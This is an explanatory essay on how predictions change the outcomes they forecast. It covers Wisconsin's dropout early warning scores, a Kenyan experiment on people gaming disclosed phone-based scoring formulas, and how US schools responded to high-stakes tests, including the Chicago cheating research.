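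The system gave each pupil a score from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage chance of graduating on time, with a margin of error that was usually about three points. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a guide for school staff, explains how scores were turned into categories. A pupil was high risk, shown in red, if the score plus the margin was below 78.5. A pupil was low risk, shown in green, if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and everyone in between was yellow. In a typical year, 11% of pupils were red and 6% yellow. The department had chosen 78.5 to get a suitable number of pupils in each category, and schools could use a different cut-off.

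Staff saw the scores on a state website, which the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction updated twice a year. The main users were high-school counsellors deciding which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with pupils marked red but did not require it. It let schools choose what help to give, but offered suggestions, such as an attendance programme for a high-risk pupil with poor attendance.

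### How successful help spoils the training data

A dropout warning is supposed to be *self-defeating*, which means it should lead someone to prevent the dropout it predicts. The opposite is a *self-fulfilling* prediction, such as a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw treatment. A self-defeating prediction can spoil the training data by successfully preventing the outcome it predicted.

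In a hypothetical group of 100 pupils with similar features, 30 would not graduate on time without help. The model puts each pupil's risk at 30%. Schools help everyone with a risk of 25% or more, so all 100 get help, and 12 of the 30 now graduate on time. The new records include the 18 pupils who still didn't graduate on time, but they omit the help that all 100 received. A model retrained on these records fits them well and puts the risk at 18%. That is below the cut-off, so schools stop helping such pupils, and 30 in every 100 again fail to graduate on time.

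Wisconsin's model could make this mistake because none of its listed features describes tutoring, counselling or any other help. But the mistake would have taken years to develop, because each year the department fitted new models to the five most recent cohorts whose graduation outcomes it knew. The grade 8 model for 2020–21 was therefore trained on pupils who were in grade 8 between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Schools had received DEWS scores for at least three of those five cohorts.

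Suppose the 100 pupils recur every year and the state retrains on this timetable. Schools help the first seven cohorts. When the first of these enters the training data, the estimated risk falls only to 27.6%, because the other four cohorts in the average had no help. The second lowers it to 25.2% and the third to 22.8%, which is below the 25% threshold, so the warning disappears. The next seven cohorts get no help, until enough of their failures have reached the records to push the estimate back above 25%. By then, 84 pupils who would have graduated on time with help have failed to do so, and the cycle starts again.

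To prevent this, schools need to record who got help, what kind and when, and the state needs to keep the prediction that each pupil received. Suppose counsellors have time for only 50 of the 100 pupils. Nine of those 50 fail to graduate, and so do 15 of the other 50. Without a record of the help, a retrained model estimates the risk at 24% and drops the warning. With the record, an analyst can fit the model to only the unhelped pupils and correctly estimate the risk without help at 30%. This works only if the two groups were alike before the help began. If counsellors chose the pupils most at risk, the estimate will be too low. If they help all 100, even perfect records will contain no recent unhelped pupils to fit the model to.

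### Forecasts that stay right

No method can find a single forecast for the 100 pupils that remains correct after schools act on it. A forecast of 25% or more gets the pupils help, which lowers their risk to 18%, while a lower forecast leaves their risk at 30%. The usual proof that retraining settles on a stable model does not apply here, because the pupils' risk changes abruptly at the cut-off.

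In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always make valid forecasts when forecasts affect only outcomes, even if outcomes react abruptly, as long as the forecaster may choose at random between numbers. Valid forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that about 25% of the pupils with a forecast of about 25% fail to graduate, and the same is true within any group that someone has decided in advance to check. The method corrects its forecasting rule after each outcome and at the end picks at random from all the rules it has used.

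For the 100 pupils, a calibrated forecast would switch at random between 25% and very slightly less. About 42 pupils would get the higher number and receive help, while the other 58 would get the lower number and no help. Around 25 of the 100 would then fail to graduate, as forecast. If schools helped everyone, only 18 would fail, but the 30% forecast that prompted the help would look 12 points too high. A school should still prefer the inaccurate forecast, because about seven more pupils would graduate.

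Perdomo gives a more extreme example. Suppose the real chance of an event is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. The calibrated forecast is about 50%, which makes the event as unpredictable as a coin toss and gives an average squared error of 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecast of 0% or 100% has an error of only 0.01. If the event is graduation, a forecast of 100% leads to 99% of pupils graduating and a forecast of 0% leads to 1%, but the two are equally accurate, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

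Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their trade-off between changing a population and learning about it with the records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%, which they treat as a response to a job centre's predictions. Their theory guarantees that a model retrained on the changed records has an error on the wider population at most 0.30 higher than its error on the training data, on a scale where predicting 50% for everyone scores 0.69. Ordinary sampling accounts for only 0.01 of this worst-case limit, and the 3% who changed account for the other 0.29. The actual difference may be far smaller.

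### Pupils on either side of the cut-off

Perdomo and colleagues evaluated DEWS with data on about 215,000 pupils from four cohorts. The system was good at ranking pupils by risk. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow and just under 70% of those labelled red. A randomly chosen graduate had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time.

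The scores were too low when read as percentage chances of graduating. White pupils with scores around 35 graduated about 80% of the time. Successful help could explain part of this gap, since it makes pupils do better than forecast, but it cannot be the main explanation because no estimate of the benefit of a warning comes close to 45 percentage points.

The warnings could rank pupils accurately without helping them. To test whether they helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Comparing all red pupils with all green pupils would not work, because the red pupils were in more trouble from the start. A pupil whose score plus margin is 78.4 is red, and one at 78.6 is yellow. These two pupils are nearly identical, and one more day off sick could have decided which colour each got. An analyst draws one line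 through the graduation rates of pupils just below 78.5 and another through the rates just above it. If the colour makes no difference, the lines meet at the cut-off. If red pupils get extra help that works, graduation is higher on the red side, and the gap between the lines at the cut-off is the effect.

This method would fail if teachers could move favoured pupils' scores across the cut-off to get them help. Perdomo and colleagues found no cluster of scores next to the cut-off, and pupils on either side of it had similar attendance, race and family income.

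The main comparison used 1,888 pupils within one point of the cut-off. Being labelled red instead of yellow raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to about 12. Being labelled yellow instead of green raised it by 2.2 points, and again the interval included zero. The larger estimate is not very stable. It falls to 2.4 points when the comparison includes pupils up to two points from the cut-off, and rises to 5.7 when it includes only those within half a point.

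The warnings may have changed little because schools lacked the money, staff or training to act on them, or they may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect. The Markup reported that they had no effect at all, but the interval does not rule out a modest one.

The study was too imprecise to reliably detect a true gain much smaller than ten points. Its confidence interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so if the true gain were five points, a study like this would find a statistically significant effect only about three times in ten. Yet a five-point gain would be well worth having. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, about 7,000 of them labeled red, so a gain of that size for all 7,000 would mean about 350 more on-time graduates a year.

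The comparison could also miss help that schools gave, if they helped red and yellow pupils alike or set their own cut-offs. Perdomo and colleagues tried to leave out districts that never looked at the scores, but the login records start only in 2018, when the pupils in the study had already entered high school. Logging in is also a weak sign of use. About two-thirds of districts logged in each year, but only 38% of the 80 that answered The Markup's informal survey used the predictions.

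### Trials of early warning systems

Randomised trials offer better evidence on whether schools lacked the means to act. Jared Knowles, who built DEWS, co-wrote *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016), which discussed a rival system as a model for getting schools to use predictions. That system, the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), gives schools a seven-step routine for reviewing data and choosing help.

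Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 37 high schools to adopt EWIMS and 36 to wait a year. By the end of that year, 10% of pupils in the EWIMS schools were chronically absent, against 14% in the schools that waited, and 21% had failed a course, against 26%. But the share of pupils with too few credits to graduate on time was 14% in both groups. The EWIMS schools had been told to watch absences and failed courses as warning signs. Both predict whether pupils will graduate, but as Faria and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows whether reducing them raises graduation rates.

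The EWIMS schools didn't review their data more often or offer more kinds of help than the other schools. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System* reports that only two carried out the full routine to even a moderate degree, and eight gave up during the year. It lists limited staff time among the common problems. According to Perdomo and colleagues' summary, a two-year trial of a similar system in 41 schools had similar findings.

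A much larger trial in Guatemala tested the list of names separately from the rest of the programme. *Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* (Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, 2021) covers about 4,000 primary schools, where roughly a third of pupils dropped out before the next stage of school. Some schools received a half-day of training on how to keep pupils in education. Others received the same training plus either reminders or a list of the pupils a statistical model rated most at risk. Dropout fell by 1.3 percentage points overall, and the list had no detectable effect beyond that of the training.

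This is surprising, because under an earlier scheme the teachers themselves had flagged fewer than 5% of the pupils who went on to drop out. Haimovich and colleagues suspect that some teachers deliberately held back warnings, since each flag brought them extra paperwork. If so, they were gaming the official count of pupils at risk.

Predictions can do more when staff can act on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* mentions a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised graduation by seven percentage points. But when Dee, Gibbs and colleagues tested an established support programme on 2,528 pupils in two poor urban districts, they found only a small, statistically insignificant effect on graduation (*Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment*).

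A risk score doesn't show a school what kind of help a pupil needs. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a model in which success requires two things, say free time to study and a grasp of earlier mathematics. If a quarter of pupils lack each, independently, then out of every 16 pupils, nine have both, three lack only time, three lack only mathematics, and one lacks both. A perfect prediction identifies the seven who will fail. If the school can give each of them one kind of help and tutors all seven in mathematics, three will succeed. If it knew what each pupil lacked, six could succeed. DEWS did give some indication of the cause, with separate risk levels for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test scores, but a count of missed days doesn't explain why a pupil stays at home.

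The trials suggest that a list of names achieves little by itself, which supports the view that Wisconsin's schools lacked the means to act. They don't rule out a small benefit, since a gain of two or three points for pupils labelled red would be consistent with both the trials and the comparison at the cut-off.

### Choosing schools instead of pupils

If schools can do little with a list of names, the state might do better to choose whole schools for extra help. Perdomo and colleagues tested this by training two new models, one on every feature and the other only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, local incomes and spending per pupil. Of the 11% of pupils whom the first model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the second model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters, because if help adds five percentage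 points to the chances of anyone who isn't almost certain to graduate, both lists lead to the same number of extra graduates.

That conclusion depends on how help works. Of every 1,000 pupils chosen, 390 will not graduate on time if the full model is used, compared with 320 for the simpler one. If help enables two in five of them to graduate on time, as in the example of the 100 pupils, it produces 156 extra graduates from the first list and 128 from the second. The simpler model also misses struggling pupils in successful schools. But it is cheap, needs no individual pupil's race or disciplinary record, and suits help that can only be given to a whole school, such as smaller classes. Helping whole schools is also practical in Wisconsin because five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

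### False alarms and labels

The Markup found that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues, who called the system accurate, found a similar rate: about 70% of pupils labelled red graduated. A red label meant that a pupil's estimated chance of graduating was below 78.5%, and most pupils with a 70% chance will graduate. Their risk of not graduating was still about three times the state average. Some false alarms may have been successes, since a pupil who graduates because of the warning counts as an error. In the example of the 100 pupils, successful help raises the share of false alarms from 70% to 82%.

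Staff and pupils could easily mistake the label for a final judgment, though. Sara Croney, a district superintendent, told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a programme that included sending disruptive children to a separate classroom. Kennise Perry, a former pupil who thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, said of such labels, "you're not even giving them a chance". In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black pupils describe their shock at learning in their third year of high school that the system existed and that it used their race.

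If a label lowers what teachers expect of a pupil, the prediction could become self-fulfilling, and the resulting failures would make the model look accurate. The comparison at the cut-off is somewhat reassuring because it measures the benefit of any help minus the harm of the label. Its interval makes it unlikely that being labelled red instead of yellow lowered the graduation rate by more than about two percentage points. But the comparison covers only pupils near the cut-off, and the label may have affected pupils with much lower scores differently. It also doesn't measure how pupils felt about being labelled.

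The Markup also reported that the predictions were wrong more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores of non-White pupils were closer to their real chances of graduating. Both findings can be true if The Markup's figure is the share of eventual graduates who got a red label. A group with lower graduation rates has more members near the cut-off, so a larger share of its graduates get a red label, even when every score is accurate. Perdomo and colleagues were more worried about the order in which pupils would get help. Among pupils with a real graduation rate of 80%, White pupils had scores of about 35 and non-White pupils about 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally at risk.

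The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the analysis was not racist but "math that reflects our systems", and that the state needed such tools because its education system was unequal. Civil rights lawyers disagreed. American law allows a public body to treat people differently by race only if doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Preventing dropout might be such a purpose, but García Mathewson explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that this defence is much weaker if the system doesn't work. In September 2023 the department told García Mathewson that it was studying its early warning systems and considering changes. On 12 October it stopped providing the scores and advised districts to keep using local data to prevent dropout.

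## A phone-based score in Kenya whose formula was disclosed

Some of Wisconsin's pupils learned only years later that the state had been scoring them, so they had no chance to game the score. A lender that publishes its formula, by contrast, shows every applicant what to change. Fear of gaming is a common reason for keeping such formulas secret, but European Union law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Kenya that compared the accuracy of scoring formulas people could read with that of formulas kept secret. The experiment also tested formulas designed in advance to withstand gaming, an idea from strategic classification.

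### Cut-offs and the cost of faking

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes scoring as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then reads the rule and may change some features, and the designer knows how much effort or money each change takes. People want to be accepted, but not if the changes take more than acceptance is worth to them. The designer wants each decision to match what the person was like before the change. Because the designer moves first, the rule can allow for people's reactions in advance, whereas retraining only responds to gaming that has already happened.

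Suppose a college wants to accept applicants whose true score on some scale is 60 or more. A place is worth 1 to each applicant, and each faked point costs 0.1, which is the *manipulation cost*, the cost of shifting a feature by a given amount. Applicants will fake up to ten points, because faking more would cost more than the place is worth. If the college publishes a cut-off of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets in, so it has to publish a cut-off of 70 to accept only those with a true score of 60 or more.

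The higher cut-off restores accuracy but burdens applicants. Suppose there are ten applicants for every point on the scale. With the cut-off at 60, the 100 applicants between 50 and 60 fake an average of five points each, for a total burden of 50. With the cut-off at 70, the 100 applicants between 60 and 70 do the same. The total burden is still 50, but it now falls on people who deserve their places. The college also rejects anyone with a true score of 62 who refuses to fake.

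The college does worse when faking is harder for some applicants than for others. Suppose that each faked point is a burden of 0.2 to half the applicants, perhaps because they have less free time, so they can fake only five points. With the cut-off at 70, the college rejects the 25 of them whose true scores are between 60 and 65. A cut-off of 65 would let those 25 in, but it would also admit 25 applicants with true scores between 55 and 60 who find faking easier. Every cut-off from 65 to 70 produces 25 mistakes, and no other cut-off produces fewer, so the college can only choose how many of the mistakes are rejections of people who deserve a place and how many are admissions of people who don't.

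Several computer scientists have studied these harms. Smitha Milli and colleagues, in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), examined the burden that designers impose on people by aiming only for accuracy. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018), studied what happens when gaming a model is harder for some people than for others. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) gives designers a way to trade some accuracy for better social outcomes.

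Finding the best rule is easy for some kinds of cost and very hard for others. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs they call *separable*. In the simplest case, every set of features has a cost, and a person who moves to a more costly set bears the difference. A family with 50 books that wants to own 100 pays for 50 more. Features that people can change for free don't help to tell them apart, so the designer can rank people by the cost of their features, try each possible cut-off on past records, and keep the one with the fewest mistakes.

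Hardt and colleagues proved that when the cost function can take any form, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that is only locally optimal is also hard, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. Both results concern the worst case. In practice, designers also seldom know the cost of faking. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, but they had to assume how much revenue a spammer would lose by making changes such as removing a malicious link.

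### Measuring the cost of faking phone use

In Kenya, many people borrow small sums through apps that decide whether to lend based on how applicants use their phones. By one 2018 estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have learned to game these apps. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a single day and vanished.

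The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build a similar app and install it on the phones of 1,557 adults. The app recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, the apps people opened and the battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid participants according to what a formula predicted about them, such as their income.

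Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday. In *control* weeks participants had no task, so the app recorded their ordinary behavior. A *simple* challenge paid for one behavior, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. (A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.) The researchers picked the behavior and the rate at random, and sometimes deducted money instead of adding it. Because the rates were random, any consistent difference in behavior between people on different rates was a response to the money.

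Their model of this response needs three quantities: a person's natural level of the behavior, the *weight* β that the formula puts on it (the payment for each extra unit), and its manipulation cost *c*. If the person shifts the behavior by *d* units, the payment rises by βd, and the effort costs ½cd². Each further unit is harder than the last. The person stops when one more unit would cost as much as it pays, which happens when cd = β. So

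shift = β / c

If a behavior has a weight of 2 and a cost of 0.5, a person changes it by 4 units, which adds 8 to their score. If the weight is the same but the cost is 10, they change it by only 0.2 units, which adds 0.4.

The last column of this table applies the formula to a payment of one cent per unit. The costs come from the online appendix to the latest version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

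| Behavior | Estimated cost | Expected weekly change for 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Day on which the person uses a WhatsApp-related app | 35.4 | 0.03 |

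Texts were the easiest behavior to fake, and calls cost more than ten times as much. Getting calls was harder than making them, but getting texts was almost as easy as sending them, perhaps because people reply to texts. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, possibly to ask their contacts to call them.

Complicated statistics were harder to change than simple counts. The estimated cost of making the daily number of texts vary a lot was 92, and the cost of adding a second to the average length of a call was over three million. The second figure probably means only that the experiment detected no response, because the estimation method pushes costs towards infinity when evidence of a response is weak.

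People also differed in how easily they could game the score. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could shift a behavior about twice as far for the same reward as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming only 9% easier than the rest, so a designer could not identify the people best at it by asking about their skills.

### Formulas that allow for gaming

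A standard formula assumes that behavior will stay as it was in the training data. If *y* is the payment that a person ought to get, *x* is the person's natural behavior and α is a constant, it chooses the α and β that minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)²

The *strategy-robust* formula replaces natural behavior with the behavior that the formula itself will cause:

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

The weight now appears twice, so the method accounts in advance for the extra gaming that a larger weight will attract. The resulting formula fits the training data slightly worse but fits better once people respond to it.

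Gaming reduces accuracy only when it raises some people's scores more than others', because the designer can subtract an equal rise from the constant. Suppose the weight is 2, the difficulty of gaming is 0.5 for half the people and 1 for the rest, and the designer cannot tell who is who. Their scores rise by 8 and 4. The designer subtracts the average, 6, which leaves half the scores 2 points too high and the other half 2 points too low. If the designer halves the weight to 1, the scores rise by 2 and 1, and the remaining error is only half a point. But a smaller weight also captures less of the real difference between people, so the method chooses the weight that minimizes the two kinds of error combined.

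Björkegren and colleagues first tried this on simulated people, half of whom could game ten times as easily as the others. A standard regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. The robust formula had an error of about 7 in both situations. They chose the simulation's settings to show how bad the problem can get, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real lending. In another simulation, the people who deserved higher payments also found gaming easier, and gaming made the standard formula more accurate.

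The formulas for income in Kenya show the adjustment on a smaller scale. The standard formula added 0.625 shillings for each call a person made and 0.065 for each text received, and deducted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust formula lowered the weight on calls slightly, to 0.542, and cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107. It ignored texts received and instead deducted 0.121 for each evening text. The method counts only prediction errors, not the effort people put into gaming the formula, but smaller weights reduce that effort too. In the model, effort rises with the square of the weight, so the lower weight on texts sent should cut the effort spent manipulating them by more than 90%.

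### Secret and disclosed formulas

In the final eight weeks, from November 2019 to January 2020, complete formulas set participants' payments. A typical challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that the person was a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people for appearing intelligent, married or skilled with technology, or for having many friends. The researchers randomly varied whether the formula was standard or robust, and whether the participant could see it. For example, a disclosed income formula might pay 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts the person sent and 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls they made. Participants who could see the formula also got a calculator with sliders to try out different numbers.

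Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each payment with what the person's true characteristic would have earned. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) across all the characteristics they tested.

| Condition | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with nothing to gain by gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Secret formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
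| Disclosed formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. Switching to the robust formula and disclosing it produced an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard formula. The robust formula's own error was 11% higher when disclosed than when secret. The 23% and 9.3% estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 11% to 35% and 1% to 18%, respectively.

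Earlier versions of the study gave different figures. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) put the loss from disclosure at 23% for standard formulas and about 8% for robust ones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) put it at 17% and 6%. In every version, the robust formula removed more than half of the loss.

Disclosed robust formulas were more accurate than disclosed standard ones, by a margin that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. This result depends on pooling all the characteristics. For income alone, the error was $3.48 with the robust formula and $3.68 with the standard one, a difference that could easily be luck because fewer than 100 people saw each formula.

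Secrecy protected the formulas because people guessed badly. Participants who knew only that the app was looking for high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, both of which lowered their payment, although these shifts were small enough to be chance. Across all the formulas, only 39% of the estimated shifts in behavior were in the direction that paid when the formula was secret, compared with 75% when it was disclosed. But secrecy was unusually strong in the experiment, because each challenge lasted a week and nobody faced a secret formula after seeing a disclosed one for the same characteristic. Real borrowers can apply repeatedly and compare notes, as the man with 30 SIM cards did. If a lender's formula has already leaked, publishing it will reduce its accuracy less.

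Two details in the appendix weaken the headline figures. First, Björkegren and colleagues preferred characteristics for which the standard and robust formulas differed substantially. They acknowledge that this tends to select formulas that are easier to game, so 23% may be too high for a typical formula. Second, some people had already been paid, in a simple challenge, to change one of the behaviors in the formula. Excluding these people, the disclosed robust formula still had a lower error than the disclosed standard one ($4.11 against $4.68), but the standard formula's error was higher when it was secret ($5.12) than when it was disclosed. The $5.12 figure is too uncertain to overturn the main result, but it suggests that the advantage of robust formulas is better established than exactly how much disclosure increases error.

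Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences between participants in income or intelligence. For intelligence, the correct payment was $10 for people above the median on a reasoning test and nothing for everyone else. The benchmark is a flat $5 for everybody, which would be wrong by $5.00 each time. According to the model, the standard formula's typical error would be $4.97 if nobody gamed it and $4.99 if people could see it. Disclosure would raise the error by less than half of one percent but remove about half of the little information the formula had. The robust formula would keep most of that information, with an error of about $4.98 after disclosure.

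### From weekly payments to real loans

The stakes in the experiment were low. Payments under disclosed formulas averaged less than $4 a week, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, which was $4.80 according to one study. But participants could change only a small part of their payment by gaming the formula. Those who saw an income formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts than in control weeks, though both estimates are very uncertain. At the standard formula's weights, these changes were worth about 15 cents.

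In the model, a reward ten times as large produces a shift ten times as large. This may underestimate the shift for a real loan, because the model assumes that people keep using the same methods. With enough money at stake, someone might write a program that sends texts automatically, or sell that as a service. Faking would then become easier, and estimates from a low-stakes experiment would no longer hold.

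The formulas were also simpler than those lenders use. Each was linear and had at most three features, partly so that participants could read it on a small screen. A lender's model may combine hundreds of features in ways that no applicant could follow, even with full access to it. Disclosing such a model might lead to less gaming, but it would give applicants less of the understanding that disclosure is meant to provide.

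The experiment measured only gaming, because making phone calls doesn't make anyone richer or more intelligent. In lending, some of the changes people make to raise their scores could also make them better borrowers. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed qualifying for larger loans among their top five reasons for saving money in their mobile accounts. People with savings may be more likely to repay. If so, a robust formula that gave savings less weight because people can easily change them would discourage a useful habit.

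The model of behavior predicted that disclosure would raise the standard formula's error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust formula was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that would lead to a lot of gaming, even when its estimate of the amount of gaming is wrong.

Overestimating gaming can still hurt people. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that people do not weigh effort against reward as exactly as the theory assumes. Some give up on gaming that would benefit them because they give the effort more weight than the reward, or because they think they are too far from the cut-off. A rule designed on the assumption that they will game is then too strict, which the paper calls *over-defense*. If none of the applicants in the college example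 faked anything, a cut-off of 70 would reject all 100 applicants between 60 and 70. The opposite mistake, *under-defense*, happens when people game more than the designer expected, for instance because they overestimate their chances.

A lender that wants to avoid both mistakes has to measure how its own customers respond, which takes a lot of time and work. The researchers in Kenya spent 19 weeks enrolling participants and running control weeks and simple challenges before they tested a complete formula. A lender that already uses a formula could adapt the method, but it would still have to vary the weights randomly between customers, and so would treat similar applicants differently for a while.

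Cheaper methods gave mixed results. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each payment. Their answers implied that the hardest of seven common behaviors was about one and a half times as hard to fake as the easiest, whereas the experiment put the ratio at about 100. Even so, the model predicts that a formula based on these guesses would remove about four-fifths of the extra error from disclosing the income formula, though none of it for intelligence. Dropping the half of the behaviors that were easiest to fake worked almost as well as the full method for income. For intelligence, it also removed the behaviors that predicted best, and the resulting formula was slightly less accurate than the standard one even when people could see both.

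## US school tests that carry rewards and penalties

School tests are harder to judge than the Kenyan example. Making extra phone calls there did not raise anyone's income, but a teacher who tries to raise test scores may also teach pupils something. When scores rise after a government attaches penalties to them, the rise may reflect learning, gaming or both, and American researchers have spent decades trying to separate the two.

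### What depended on the scores

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and maths, mainly to show parents and teachers how a child was doing. New management then attached two penalties to it, described in *Rotten Apples*, a study of cheating by teachers (Jacob and Levitt, 2002). If fewer than 15% of a school's pupils reached the national norm in reading, the city put the school on probation and could eventually close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 also had to reach a minimum score in both subjects to move up a grade. In 1997 the minimum was roughly the 20th percentile nationally. Pupils who missed it went to summer school and retook the test, and about a fifth of third-graders repeated the year.

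The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, extended penalties for schools to the whole country. States had to test pupils in reading and maths every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and at least once in high school. The stated goal was for every pupil to be proficient by 2014, and each school had to make "adequate yearly progress" towards it, overall and within particular groups of pupils. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and kept falling short faced increasingly severe sanctions, such as having to let pupils transfer elsewhere or having to replace staff. Each state wrote its own test and chose its own pass mark.

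In 2015 Congress replaced the No Child Left Behind Act with a law that kept the annual tests but let states decide most of the consequences. State tests still serve mainly to hold schools accountable. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a comparison of state and national test results, reports that state tests have also had consequences for individual teachers or pupils in some places and years.

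### How schools responded

The mildest response is to spend more time on what the test covers. If a school moves an hour a week from art to fractions, its pupils will probably learn more about fractions, and the higher score reflects that. But they miss what they would have learned in art. In a 2006 report by the Center on Education Policy, a research organisation in Washington, 71% of school districts had cut primary-school time in at least one subject to make room for reading and maths. Science is the only other subject with good national data. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, found no effect of the Act on science scores, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

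Teachers can narrow their lessons further, to the form of the questions. Suppose a state test has a question on area every year, always with a rectangle whose two sides are labelled. Pupils can learn to multiply the two numbers without understanding area. Their scores on that question will rise by much more than their understanding of area, and they will be stuck if they have to work out how many tiles cover an L-shaped floor on another test.

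Texas made it easy to drill pupils for its tests in the 1990s, because it published the questions after each exam and kept the content mostly unchanged from 1994 to 1999. The share of pupils who passed the eighth-grade maths test rose from about 58% to 91% in six years, an increase that became known as the "Texas miracle". But Deming, Cohodes and colleagues note in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* that pupils who passed the state's tenth-grade maths test often struggled with the exam at the end of a first algebra course.

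A pass mark also gives schools a reason to concentrate on some pupils at the expense of others. If the pass mark is 60, raising one pupil from 57 to 61 adds a pass to the school's total, while raising another from 25 to 50 adds nothing, even though the second pupil has learned far more. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, found such a pattern in Chicago. After the city and then the federal government introduced penalties, pupils in the middle of the range did better, but the weakest did not improve in reading or math, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. They conclude that the choice of pass mark determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different ability.

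In Chicago, learning rose for some pupils and may have fallen for others. It is unclear how common this is elsewhere. In national data, Dee and Jacob found that the No Child Left Behind Act raised fourth-grade maths scores more at the 10th percentile than at the 90th. Pupils at the 10th percentile were well below every state's pass mark, so schools across the country cannot all have given up on them. Chicago's schools may still have done so, since a national average can rise while one city's weakest pupils do not improve.

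Schools can also raise their pass rate without improving learning by keeping weak pupils out of the tested group. If 72 of 100 pupils would pass and the school exempts ten who would fail, its pass rate rises from 72% to 80%. Deming and colleagues cite research which found that Texas schools classified low scorers as needing special education, held them back in ninth grade so that they did not reach the tenth-grade test, or encouraged them to drop out. Special-education placements also increased in Chicago after the 1996 rules.

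### Altered answers in Chicago and Atlanta

Some teachers changed pupils' answers. In Chicago they had the opportunity because school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets before sending them off, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones.

Jacob and Levitt searched pupils' answers to every test question from 1993 to 2000 for evidence that teachers had cheated. Their data covered grades 3 to 7 and more than 40,000 classes, counting each year's class separately. They combined two statistical indicators of cheating.

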